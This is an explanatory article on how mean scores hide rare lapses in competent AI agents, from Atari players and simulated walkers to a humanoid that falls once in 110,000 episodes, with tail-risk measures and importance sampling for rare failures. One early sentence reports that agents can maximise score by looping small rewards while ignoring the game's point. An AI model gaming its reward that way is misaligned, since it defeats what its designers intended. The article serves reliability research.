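# Intermittent failures of competent AI agents and the average scores that hide them

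## What an average score records and what it leaves out

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes a series of actions in an environment. Examples include a program that plays a video game, the software that steers a robot arm, and a language model that changes airline bookings by calling the airline's tools. Many competent agents still occasionally fail at tasks they normally do well. Researchers mostly judge agents by an average, such as the mean score per game or the share of test tasks solved, and that average can stay high, or even rise, while the occasional failures continue.

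### How agents get their scores

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a trained neural network. A policy can assign a probability to each available action, so the same agent may act differently on two visits to the same state. An episode, or run, is one attempt from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, and the mean return is the average return over many episodes.

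*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes this set-up for a collection of about sixty Atari 2600 games that became a standard test for learning agents. An episode usually ends when the player loses its last life, and the return is the game score. Language agents are mostly scored more coarsely. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of checking the results. The agent earns 1 for each task it solves and 0 otherwise, and the benchmark score is the share of tasks solved. This score is also a mean return, with a single reward at the end of each episode.

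The mean is a reasonable summary when the reward assigns the right value to every event and the agent will be run a great many times. The total is then close to the mean multiplied by the number of episodes, and nothing else about the scores affects it much. But the reward may assign the wrong value to some events. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeating a loop of small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the point of the game. A reward can also subtract too few points for a serious mistake. And some losses cannot be offset by gains at all, such as when an agent does nine jobs quickly but loses a company's customer records in the tenth.

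### Lapses and other kinds of failure

An agent playing a platform game might jump over 999 of every 1,000 pits and fall into the other one. That fall is a lapse, a momentary failure of a skill the agent shows on most comparable occasions. The lapse rate is the probability of a lapse each time the agent needs the skill, here 0.1%.

If the same agent never learned to climb ladders and falls off nearly every one, it has a missing skill. Missing skills are comparatively easy to find, since almost any test with a ladder will expose the problem. An agent can also fail because conditions have changed. If someone makes gravity heavier or redraws the scenery, the agent's jumping gets worse throughout because the game no longer resembles the one it trained on. A lapse happens in the unchanged game, at pits the agent would usually clear.

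Now suppose the falls have a different cause. The agent clears every pit except those with a bird hovering over the left edge, which it misjudges nearly every time, and one pit in a thousand has a bird. The number of falls is the same as before. This is a triggered lapse, which is rare in ordinary use but nearly certain once a particular situation arises. Chance lapses occur at a roughly steady rate whatever the level looks like, but the rate of triggered lapses depends on how often the situation comes up. That can change suddenly, with a new level full of birds or an opponent who has worked out when to release one. The distinction between a lapse and a missing skill is partly a matter of description, because one could always say that the agent lacks the skill of jumping pits with birds. "Lapse" seems the better word as long as nobody would have thought those pits any different from the rest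 before noticing the bird.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model produces a particular behaviour on any one attempt at that query. Two models might each fail on 0.1% of queries overall, but one has a 0.1% chance of failing on every query, while the other fails every time on one query in a thousand and never on the rest. Telling them apart requires asking the same questions repeatedly, because asking each question once would give both models about the same failure rate.

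Real errors cluster a good deal. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took school arithmetic problems, varied the names and numbers to get about 100,000 versions of each, and recorded where three small language models went wrong. They had each model answer a version several times and counted a failure only when the majority vote was wrong, which filters out most one-off slips. In a problem about coloured juggling balls, about 82% of the failures of one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, came in versions where two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. In one answer, the model correctly worked out that there were 84 golf balls but then calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. The 82% is a share of the errors, not the failure rate on versions with two sevenths, so the fraction may be only part of the trigger. The problems were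 also single questions, not series of actions. Still, the model could plainly multiply fractions in most cases, and no accuracy figure would have shown that its errors were concentrated on two sevenths.

### Where the errors average out

An episode's return is a sum, so it combines failures with successes even before scores are averaged across episodes. Suppose the platform game has 200 pits per episode and the lapse rate is 0.1%. The chance of clearing every pit is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%, so about 18% of episodes contain at least one fall. If each fall lowers the score by 2%, an average of 0.2 falls per episode lowers the mean by 0.4%. Someone who sees a mean score of 99.6 out of a possible 100 would be unlikely to guess that nearly one episode in five contains a fall.

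In practice, the 0.4-point loss would probably not be detectable. If luck elsewhere in the game gives scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean of 100 episodes has a standard error of 1 point, two and a half times the size of the effect. Distinguishing this agent from an otherwise identical one that never lapses would take about 5,000 episodes of each at two standard errors. The loss is also small because the game's scoring lets later reward make up for the fall. If a fall ended the episode with a score of zero, the same lapse rate would lower the mean by 18%. Small error rates matter so much in long software tasks for this reason, since one mistake can make the whole job fail.

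Averaging across episodes can hide much larger failures. An agent that scores 90 in every episode has the same mean return as one that scores 100 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth. A mean need not match any actual result. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,000 agents trained with the same learning algorithm, the deep Q-network (DQN), to drive an underpowered car up a hill. Their mean return was about −425, but most scored near −450 and a smaller group near −250. These differences are between separately trained agents, whereas a lapse shows up between episodes of a single trained agent, but averaging can hide both kinds of variation. Researchers have since measured such differences in Atari players and simulated walkers with equal average scores.

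Benchmarks also average across tasks. An agent that solves 90 tasks out of 100 may fail the same ten every time, which points to missing skills, or it may have a 10% chance of failing each task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the usual accuracy figure for hiding this difference and for scoring a formatting error and the deletion of a user's files as the same zero. Testers can distinguish the two cases by running each task several times and checking whether every attempt succeeds, as some now do with customer-service agents.

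Evidence is mixed on whether agents become more consistent as their average scores improve. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of agents on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, reports that agents with identical mean accuracy can differ substantially in consistency from run to run, though in its small sample the more accurate agents were also more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Kim and colleagues compared models that all scored above 99.9% on the same arithmetic problem and found that failure rates still differed by a factor of up to 2.4 (0.0254% against 0.0614%). On a test of a few hundred questions, the models with those two failure rates would most likely both have scored 100%.

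### Measures of the low end

The simplest remedy is to publish the whole distribution of returns, as a histogram or as a curve showing the share of episodes that score above each threshold. The low-scoring end of that distribution is the left tail. People who want a single number often use the standard deviation, but it does not distinguish unusually high scores from unusually low ones. A lucky agent that scores 80 in nine episodes out of ten and 180 in the tenth has the same mean as the erratic agent and the same standard deviation, 30, but it never does badly.

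The minimum score is a more direct measure of bad episodes, but it depends on how many episodes are run. Additional episodes can lower the minimum but never raise it, so two agents' minima are comparable only after equal numbers of episodes. Quantiles do not drift downward in this way. The 5% quantile is the lowest score such that at least 5% of episodes score at or below it. In finance, where the same idea is applied to investment losses, it is called value at risk. A quantile marks where the tail begins but does not measure how far down it goes. Conditional value at risk does, by taking the mean score of the worst few per cent of episodes.

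| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent | Lucky agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Median | 90 | 100 | 80 |
| Lowest possible score | 90 | 0 | 80 |
| 5% quantile | 90 | 0 | 80 |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 90 | 50 | 80 |

The exact definition of conditional value at risk matters when many episodes share a score. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) defines it at level α as the mean of all returns at or below the α-quantile. For the erratic agent the 20% quantile is 100, so every episode is included and the formula gives 90, the ordinary mean. *R2L* (2025), a paper on training agents for reliable returns, instead averages the quantiles from 0 to α. This counts exactly the worst fifth of episodes, half scoring 0 and half scoring 100, and gives the 50 in the table. The two definitions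 agree when scores are finely graded.

Chan and colleagues applied their measure both during training and across repeated episodes of one fixed policy, which is where lapses occur. They compared five algorithms on simulated control tasks and four on Atari games. The algorithms with the best median scores were not always the most reliable.

But none of these measures helps much with the pit-jumper. Each episode in its worst 5% contains one to three falls, nearly always one or two, and these episodes average a little over 97 out of 100. Because a fall lowers the return so little, the left tail of the return distribution is short, and the only way to learn the lapse rate is to count the falls in the episodes.

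### Why the interquartile mean drops the tail

The interquartile mean, a widely recommended summary, deliberately leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the middle half. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended it for a different problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. Applied to episodes of the agents above, it would seem to perversely favor the erratic agent, giving it 100 and the steady agent 90.

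Researchers comparing two learning algorithms over a suite of games may be able to train each algorithm only three to ten times per game, because five training runs on fifty Atari games can take more than 1,000 days of computing on a graphics processor. They usually rescale scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. On one game, *James Bond*, two algorithms scored above 50, and a single result of that size can dominate the mean over all the games. The median has the opposite weakness, because an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. The interquartile mean is less affected by one extreme game, still responds when many games go badly, and becomes stable with far fewer training runs than the median.

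The interquartile mean is a sensible choice for comparing algorithms, and Agarwal and colleagues also urged researchers to publish the full distribution of scores, including the tail. But the interquartile mean doesn't show how reliably one agent behaves from episode to episode. In their main case study, each training run's score was already the mean of 100 episodes, so a single bad episode barely affected it, even before the interquartile mean discarded the top and bottom quarters of the scores.

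Patterson and colleagues accept the interquartile mean across many games, the use its inventors intended, but object to using it on a single environment to reduce the number of training runs. They saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In a lunar landing game, some agents flew off into space and accumulated penalties until the episode timed out, and in a cliff-walking task, a few learned to jump off immediately every time. Cutting the bottom quarter of scores removes all of these agents. Even without that cut, a small sample can miss such failures. In another environment, about 5% of training runs ended very badly, and a researcher who trains ten agents there has roughly a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of seeing none of them. For similar reasons, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because good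 behaviour 99% of the time would hide catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

### What a clean record proves

Testers often watch many episodes without seeing a failure. If the true failure rate is p per episode, the chance of n clean episodes is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. The approximation is good once n exceeds about 30. After 100 clean episodes the limit is 3%, and lowering it to one in a thousand takes 3,000.

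According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, the rule entered the medical literature in 1975, and regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out what it implies for driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

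The gap between testing and use is even wider for language models. Jones and colleagues point out that test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A model that answers a thousand test queries without a failure could still fail on 0.3% of queries, or three million in a billion, even if users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers.

The limit holds only for independent episodes from the same mixture of situations, so 3,000 clean jumps over pits without birds put no limit on how often the agent fails when a bird appears. It also assumes that the tester would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells readers who meet a report of zero adverse events to ask how thorough the search for them was. A tester who looks only at final scores will count most of the pit-jumper's falls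 as clean episodes.

Adaptive sampling can get below the 3/n limit with a manageable number of tests if the failures follow some pattern. Kim and colleagues let their program learn which numbers tended to cause errors, tested those more often, and then weighted the results to undo the bias. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer answers than uniform sampling for the same precision. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, work in stages. They take the worst responses in a first sample, say a tenth, and generate new prompts close to the ones that produced them, keeping only those that do at least as badly. They then take the worst tenth again and multiply the fractions, so three stages reach events with a probability of one in a thousand. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often a model produces runaway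 output. However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they caution against reading the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

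## Atari players and simulated walkers with equal average scores

A trained Atari agent can get very different scores when it plays the same game twice. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) measured this variation in agents trained on five games with three standard learning algorithms. They repeated each training ten times, each time with a different random seed (the starting number for a program's random choices), to produce ten separate agents. They then stopped the training and had every agent play its game 100 times. At the time, researchers commonly presented a single score from each trained agent as typical.

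In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, agents trained with the PPO algorithm averaged 209.3 points, with a standard error of 3.2. The standard error measures the precision of the mean. It shrinks as the number of games grows, even if scores vary widely, so a small value does not mean that most games ended near 209. Ten agents played 100 games each, for a total of 1,000, so the standard deviation of a single game's score was about 3.2 times the square root of 1,000, or 100 points. The scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the game's first level.

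The mean was even less informative in *Q\*bert*. Agents trained with an algorithm called A2C averaged 2,425 points, but their scores formed two peaks, and 2,425 fell between them, among the least common results. Each agent's scores had both peaks. The other two algorithms produced no such pattern, so the game itself probably didn't cause it. *Space Invaders* scores also had two peaks, but only after Clary and colleagues pooled the results of the ten agents. A single histogram of pooled scores would not distinguish these cases, though the choice of agent would matter a good deal in *Space Invaders*, whereas any of the A2C agents would be erratic in *Q\*bert*.

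This spread also makes it easy to choose the wrong agent. Choosing the agent with the highest single score tends to favor erratic agents, whose scores are more extreme in both directions. Clary and colleagues recommended publishing the whole distribution of scores for a few seeds. Playing another hundred games with a trained agent takes far less computation than training another agent.

Scores often differ between training runs simply because some runs never learn the task. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, trained one algorithm 40 times on each of five simulated control tasks. On the walking task, most of the variation came from a few runs that never learned to walk. In those runs, the network's outputs had grown so large that the joint commands stayed at their limits, which left the algorithm almost no signal to learn from. Rescaling values inside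 the network, together with other fixes, cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three. These fixes address failures to learn, and may do nothing for an agent that walks well but occasionally trips.

### Simulated walkers one update apart

Clary and colleagues recorded only final scores, which don't show whether a low *Q\*bert* score came from one fatal mistake or from clumsy play throughout. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tracked the reward step by step for simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged ant and a flat running figure called the half-cheetah. Each body's policy is a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In each training update, the learning algorithm draws a random batch of the agent's recorded experience and uses it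 to change the parameters slightly.

They saved 600 policies, ten from each of 20 training runs with each of three algorithms (PPO, TD3 and SAC). They made 1,000 variants of each policy by applying one small training update, using a different batch of experience for each variant. They then ran every variant for up to 1,000 steps and recorded its return.

To measure how often such a step went badly, they defined the left-tail probability. If Y is the return of a randomly chosen variant, then

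LTP = P(0 ≤ Y < ½ × mode of Y).

The mode is the most common return, estimated by sorting the returns into 100 bins and taking the midpoint of the fullest one. The left-tail probability is the share of variants that score less than half the mode. Suppose 950 variants of a policy score 4,000 and the other 50 score 500. The mean is 3,825 and the left-tail probability is 5%. A second policy whose variants all score 3,825 has the same mean and a left-tail probability of zero.

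Among policies with similar mean returns, some almost never lost half their usual score after an update, while others did after as many as one update in ten. Two hopper policies with similar returns had also learned visibly different gaits. One hopped upright and very steadily, though sometimes more slowly. The other had a curved, unstable gait that was sometimes faster but failed more often.

Rahn and colleagues then compared good and bad runs. For each body they picked ten TD3 policies whose left-tail probability was above zero. From the variants of each policy they took one successful run, with a return within 10% of the mean, and one failing run, with a return below half the mode. They plotted each run's cumulative reward over time. In nearly all the pairs, the two runs at first collected reward at almost exactly the same rate. In many pairs, the failing run then suddenly began to earn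 little or nothing. The two-legged walker fell over, which ended its episode. The half-cheetah's episodes do not end early, so it stayed stuck in a position that earned almost nothing, although it sometimes recovered its old pace. The low returns therefore came from sudden missteps in otherwise normal runs, not from worse walking overall.

### Why the left-tail probability is not a lapse rate

Each of these runs used a slightly different policy. Repeating a run with the same policy would have given the same result, because the networks always choose the same action in the same state, the simulator has no randomness, and every run started from the same position. A left-tail probability of 5% therefore means that one in twenty of the slightly different walkers falls, and that each of those would fall at the same step every time it was run.

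The figure still matters to anyone who trains an agent, because the finished policy is only one update away from the policy before it. If the left-tail probability at that point is 10%, one more update would have about a one in ten chance of producing a walker that falls. The paired runs also show that a walker can have the skill to walk and still fall, because the failing walker moved just as well as the other walker in its pair until the misstep.

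Inferring a single policy's lapse rate from these results requires assuming that ordinary disturbances, such as a slightly uneven floor, upset a walker much as a small change in its parameters does. This is plausible because both change the sequence of movements slightly. Rahn and colleagues suggest that policies with a small left tail may cope better with disturbances in use, but their main experiments did not test this. They did try other starting positions for three training runs each of the ant and the two-legged walker, and the tails remained long.

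Bjorck and colleagues came closer to testing disturbances when they replaced a growing share of a trained walker's actions with random ones. Its average reward declined gradually, and they concluded that the task was fairly forgiving. But an average can also decline gradually when sudden stumbles become more common in runs that had been going well. Distinguishing this from a small decline in every run would require results from the individual runs.

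Average scores were also a poor guide to reliability when Rahn and colleagues trained new networks to copy existing policies. For the two-legged walker, the mean returns of copies and originals had a correlation of 0.97, but their left-tail probabilities had a correlation of only 0.22. Someone who copied a reliable walker and checked only the copy's mean return could therefore end up with an unreliable one. For the half-cheetah, both correlations were above 0.97. On average, the copies were about as unstable as the originals.

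This kind of instability can be reduced after training. Rahn and colleagues continued training with TD3 but undid any update that noticeably lowered the worst returns among the new policy's variants, as measured by conditional value at risk. They did not use the left-tail probability to judge updates because it can be near zero for a policy that always scores badly, which has no high scores to drop from. After 40 updates, their method had lowered the left-tail probability more than ordinary training had. The method requires running many variants before accepting each update, which is practical in a fast simulator but would be much harder with a physical robot.

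A smaller experiment on four Atari games had less clear results. Returns still changed greatly after a single update, but the distributions had many different shapes, and the left-tail probability often described them poorly. Sudden falls seem to be typical of simulated walking, and the wide spread in *Breakout* scores may have a different cause.

### Falls after the usual test has ended

Tests of simulated walkers usually stop after 1,000 steps, even if the walker is still on its feet. In *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, Zhang and Ross (2021) ran some tests for up to 10,000 steps and compared two ways of training a simulated humanoid to run. The established algorithm, TRPO, discounts future rewards by multiplying them by a fixed factor for every step of delay. The best factor they found for the humanoid was 0.95, which reduces a reward 100 steps away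 to about 0.6% of its full value (0.95^100), so a fall that far ahead hardly affects training. Their own version, ATRPO, maximises the long-run average reward per step without discounting.

ATRPO outperformed TRPO by 50.1% on the 1,000-step test and by 913% on the 10,000-step test. The ATRPO humanoid completed all 10,000 steps in each of its ten runs, while the TRPO humanoid fell in all ten of its runs. The longest TRPO run lasted 4,806 steps, so the 1,000-step test would have recorded no fall in that run. But half of the TRPO runs ended within about 450 steps, so the shorter test did expose the problem, though it greatly understated it.

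A cutoff can hide more when falls are rarer. Suppose a walker has a 1 in 5,000 chance of falling at each step and earns one point per step until it falls. About 82% of its runs survive a 1,000-step test, and its mean score of about 906 out of 1,000 makes it look nearly perfect. On a 10,000-step test, only about 14% of the same walker's runs survive, and its mean score is about 4,320 out of 10,000.

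Zhang and Ross also changed what happened after a fall during training. The episode continued from a random starting position, and the agent received a penalty of 100 points. Their results depended little on the size of the penalty.

### Scores that penalise inconsistency

Researchers have proposed several ways to include consistency when they compare agents. Chan and colleagues report it separately from the mean. Besides conditional value at risk, they measure the spread of returns with the interquartile range, the distance between the scores a quarter and three quarters of the way up the distribution. Reporting these figures does not change an agent's mean score, but using them to choose an agent could mean accepting a lower one.

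Flageat, Lim and Cully, in *Beyond Expected Return*, recommend a single score, the lower confidence bound:

LCB = mean return − α × median absolute deviation.

The median absolute deviation is the median of the distances between each episode's return and the median return. The user chooses α, the number of points of mean return they would give up to reduce the deviation by one point. Setting α to zero gives the ordinary mean.

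Flageat and colleagues ran trained policies for 256 episodes each, this time repeating the same policy under random conditions. Besides SAC and TD3 they tested evolution strategies (ES), which try out many slightly altered copies of a policy and move towards the ones that score well. They also built a version of ES that rewards a low standard deviation between episodes as well as a high mean. Their results for the simulated ant show what consistency cost:

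| Training method | Mean return, random starts | Median deviation, random starts | Mean return, noisy actions | Median deviation, noisy actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 1.70 | 6,752 | 119.22 |
| TD3 | 4,796 | 0.74 | 5,003 | 107.94 |
| ES | 5,306 | 0.31 | 4,349 | 0.87 |
| ES with a reward for consistency | 5,156 | 0.11 | 4,790 | 0.55 |

Choosing the consistent version of ES over SAC lowers the mean return by about 29% in either setting. With noisy actions, the switch reduces the median deviation from 119 points to less than one, and by these figures the consistent version has the better lower confidence bound once α exceeds about 17. With only the starting position varied, SAC already deviates by less than two points in over 7,000. α would have to exceed about 1,300 to justify the switch there, and few users would give consistency that much weight. Flageat and colleagues used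 an α of 2,000 for the ant, which put the consistent version of ES first in both settings.

More consistent policies did not always have lower average scores. When Flageat and colleagues added noise to the ant's observations, SAC and TD3 had mean returns of −184 and 158, while both versions of ES scored about 4,600. They suspect that ES is steadier because it judges a policy by the average score of its altered copies. This would keep it away from the unstable regions that Rahn and colleagues found, but also from some of the highest-scoring policies.

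The median absolute deviation, though, is a poor choice for rare failures. Flageat and colleagues describe a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%. A second robot cooks a slightly worse breakfast every day and has the same mean return. If the first robot's successful breakfasts are all equally good, most of its breakfasts match the median, so its median absolute deviation is zero, like the second robot's. The two robots then have the same lower confidence bound for every value of α, and the bound does not reflect the first robot's failures.

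Flageat and colleagues chose this measure because a few outliers in a small sample hardly affect it, but the outliers are what matter to someone worried about lapses. The interquartile range is also hardly affected by failures that occur in fewer than a quarter of episodes. Burnt eggs do affect the standard deviation and conditional value at risk. If burnt eggs earn less than half the usual return, the left-tail probability over repeated runs of one robot would be 15%.

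### Agents that fail at easier games

A different kind of failure appears when researchers change the game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) built HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered Atari games, most of them meant to be no harder than the originals. They took agents trained on the original games and tested them on the altered ones without further training. They also recruited people online and included 128 of them in the final analysis. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each.

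The table gives the lowest and highest scores among agents trained with up to six algorithms. All the agent scores are interquartile means.

| Game and change | Agents, original | Agents, altered | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kangaroo*, no monkeys or coconuts | 6,244 to 14,269 | 0 to 81 | 460 | 2,431 |
| *Freeway*, all cars stopped | 27 to 34 | 0 to 35 | 18 | 36 |
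| *Bank Heist*, two police cars | 388 to 1,319 | 0 | 269 | 242 |
| *Pong*, opponent often stands still | 5 to 20 | −18 to 6 | −15 | −12 |
| *Breakout*, red paddle and ball | 41 to 391 | 2 to 76 | 8 | 10 |
| *Space Invaders*, shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 to 11,514 | 475 to 8,252 | 238 | 287 |

None of these drops is good evidence of a lapse, because the agents had not trained on the altered games. The failures are also too regular to suggest lapses. *Kangaroo* scores cannot go below zero, so an interquartile mean of zero requires about three quarters of the games to end with no points. Two of the six agents had an interquartile mean of exactly zero, and the other four were close to it.

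*Kangaroo* is the clearest case of a missing skill. The player controls a mother kangaroo who must climb to her joey while monkeys attack her, and she earns points for punching them. According to Blüml and colleagues, the agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. With the monkeys removed, a safe route to the joey was still open, and people with 15 minutes' practice used it to score well. The agents had apparently never learned it. Enough runs of the original game should eventually reveal an occasional lapse, but they would not have revealed this missing skill, because the agents kept earning points for fighting.

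In *Pong*, the missing skill is following the ball directly. The computer opponent normally moves its paddle with the ball, and earlier research found that agents use that paddle to locate the ball. Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still whenever the ball moved towards the agent. Five of the six agents then lost by 13 to 18 points on average, after winning the original game comfortably or narrowly. They were not much worse than the human beginners, who lost by 12, but they had lost nearly all of their former advantage.

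The *Freeway* agents, which steer a chicken across a busy road, may have learned routines that work around some arrangements of stopped cars and fail around others, rather than a general ability to walk past a stationary car. Both agents could cross in moving traffic. With all cars stopped, the agent trained with an algorithm called IMPALA scored 35 and the PPO agent only 8. In another version, with the cars stopped at the edge, PPO scored 39 and IMPALA 11. *Bank Heist* is harder to judge because constant pursuit by police arguably makes the game more difficult, and human players' scores fell slightly too.

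In *Breakout*, the PPO agent failed under one change of conditions but not another. It scored 391 in the original game and 413 when all the bricks were red, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red. It could clearly return a ball, but it probably no longer recognised one in the wrong colour. Some changes even raised scores. In *Star Gunner*, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 when the flying enemies stood still.

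The scores that barely changed are more likely to conceal lapses. After the shields in *Space Invaders* shifted by three pixels, PPO's score fell from 1,406 to 1,158 and IMPALA's from 11,514 to 8,252, but each agent's confidence intervals before and after the shift overlap. Either agent might have played almost every game as before and failed badly in a few. An agent could fail in one game out of five and still get nearly the same interquartile mean. Checking for such failures would require the score of every game and recordings of the lowest-scoring ones.

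## A simulated humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes

Some agents fail so rarely that even a very long test can miss the failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind trained five agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing (*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, 2018). Each agent practised for nearly 300,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. An episode started with the body in a standing pose and ended early, with a large penalty, if the head dropped below 70 centimetres. The starting poses came from runs in which another trained agent had stayed upright, so a capable agent could avoid falling from any of them.

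In tests from random starting poses, the median agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. The least reliable of the five fell once in 60,000 and the most reliable once in 180,000. Even if each fall subtracted ten times the normal episode return, falls would lower the median agent's mean return by less than 0.01%.

### How long random testing takes

If the humanoid falls on average once in 110,000 episodes, a test of 110,000 random episodes still has about a 37% chance of containing no falls. By the 3/n rule for tests with no failures, a tester needs about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the agent needed to learn the task. Most tests are far shorter, and a test of 1,000 episodes would contain no falls about 99% of the time.

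One way to find a fall in fewer episodes is to rerun the starting poses that made the agent fall during training, beginning with the most recent. For the median agent, this produced a fall after about 10,000 episodes. For one of the five agents, it never produced a fall, because that agent had learned to handle those poses but still fell from others.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

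Uesato and colleagues instead trained a failure predictor, a program that estimates the probability that the agent will fall when started in a given pose. The predictor needs many examples of falls to learn from, but the finished agent rarely falls. Earlier versions of the agent fell much more often, and the training records already contained those falls.

The predictor learned from the agent's last 200,000 training episodes. Earlier episodes were excluded because the agent fell too often for its falls to reveal much about the starting pose. The predictor estimated the chance of a fall from the starting pose, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise added to the agent's actions to make it try new things. This let it learn from the falls of weak, noisy versions of the agent while still distinguishing those versions from the finished one.

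Each round of the search for a fall drew 10,000 random poses, scored them with the predictor, and ran the agent only from the pose with the highest score. If the agent stayed up, another round began with 10,000 new poses. Scoring a pose takes far less computation than simulating an episode. If the predictor were perfect, running the single highest-scoring pose over and over would be the fastest search. But an imperfect predictor might give its top score to a harmless pose, and the search would then never end.

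They tested the same method on a simulated racing car, where the starting condition is the shape of the track and hitting a wall counts as a failure. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure.

| Method | Humanoid | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Failure predictor | 33 | 5 |

For the humanoid, the expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Drawing 100,000 candidate poses at a time instead of 10,000 reduced the median number of episodes needed to find a fall from 33 to 11, which suggests that the predictor scored the most dangerous poses highest.

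Even so, one fall in 33 episodes means the humanoid stayed up about 97% of the time from the poses the predictor rated riskiest. The falls may be triggered lapses, caused by a few poses that nearly always make the agent fall, or every chosen pose may carry a modest risk. Distinguishing between these explanations would require repeated runs from the same pose.

### From finding falls to measuring their rate

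The 33 episodes start from specially chosen poses, so they don't give the agent's failure rate. Uesato and colleagues estimated the rate with importance sampling, a standard statistical method. They tested dangerous cases more often than they naturally occur, then gave each one less weight.

Let p(x) be the probability of starting from pose x in ordinary use, q(x) the probability of starting from it in the test, and f(x) the agent's chance of falling from it. Test episode t starts from a pose xₜ drawn according to q, and Cₜ is 1 if the agent falls and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure rate after n episodes is

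P̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(xₜ) Cₜ, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

If a pose is 50 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, its weight is 1/50, and a fall from it counts as one fiftieth of a fall.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true rate. The average contribution of one episode, summed over all possible poses, is

Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x).

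The q's cancel and leave the true rate, P. This works for any choice of q, as long as every pose from which the agent can fall has some chance of appearing in the test. A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not shift its average.

The choice of q does affect the variance. Because Cₜ is always 0 or 1, the variance of one episode's contribution is

Σ p(x)² f(x)/q(x) − P².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum in this formula is at least (Σ p(x)√f(x))², with equality when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). The most precise test therefore samples each pose in proportion to its ordinary probability times the square root of its chance of causing a fall.

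Using f(x) itself, without the square root, would leave so few ordinary poses in the test that a fall from one of them would have a very large weight. If every pose carries some risk, the variance would be P − P², the same as in random testing.

### An example with two kinds of pose

Suppose that 1% of starting poses are awkward and the agent falls from them one time in 100. From all other poses it falls one time in a million. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or 0.000101, which is about one in 9,900.

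| | Awkward poses | Other poses |
|---|---|---|
| Share in ordinary use, p | 1% | 99% |
| Chance of a fall, f | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| p√f | 0.001 | 0.00099 |
| Share in the test, q | 50% | 50% |
| Weight, p/q | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Expected falls in 10,000 test episodes | 50 | 0.005 |

The values of p√f are almost equal for the two kinds of pose, so the best test takes half its poses from each. The weighted falls add up to 50 × 0.02 + 0.005 × 1.98 = 1.01, and dividing by 10,000 gives the true rate. A random test of 10,000 episodes would contain one fall on average and none 36% of the time. Random testing would need about 26 times as many episodes to reach the same precision as the half-and-half test.

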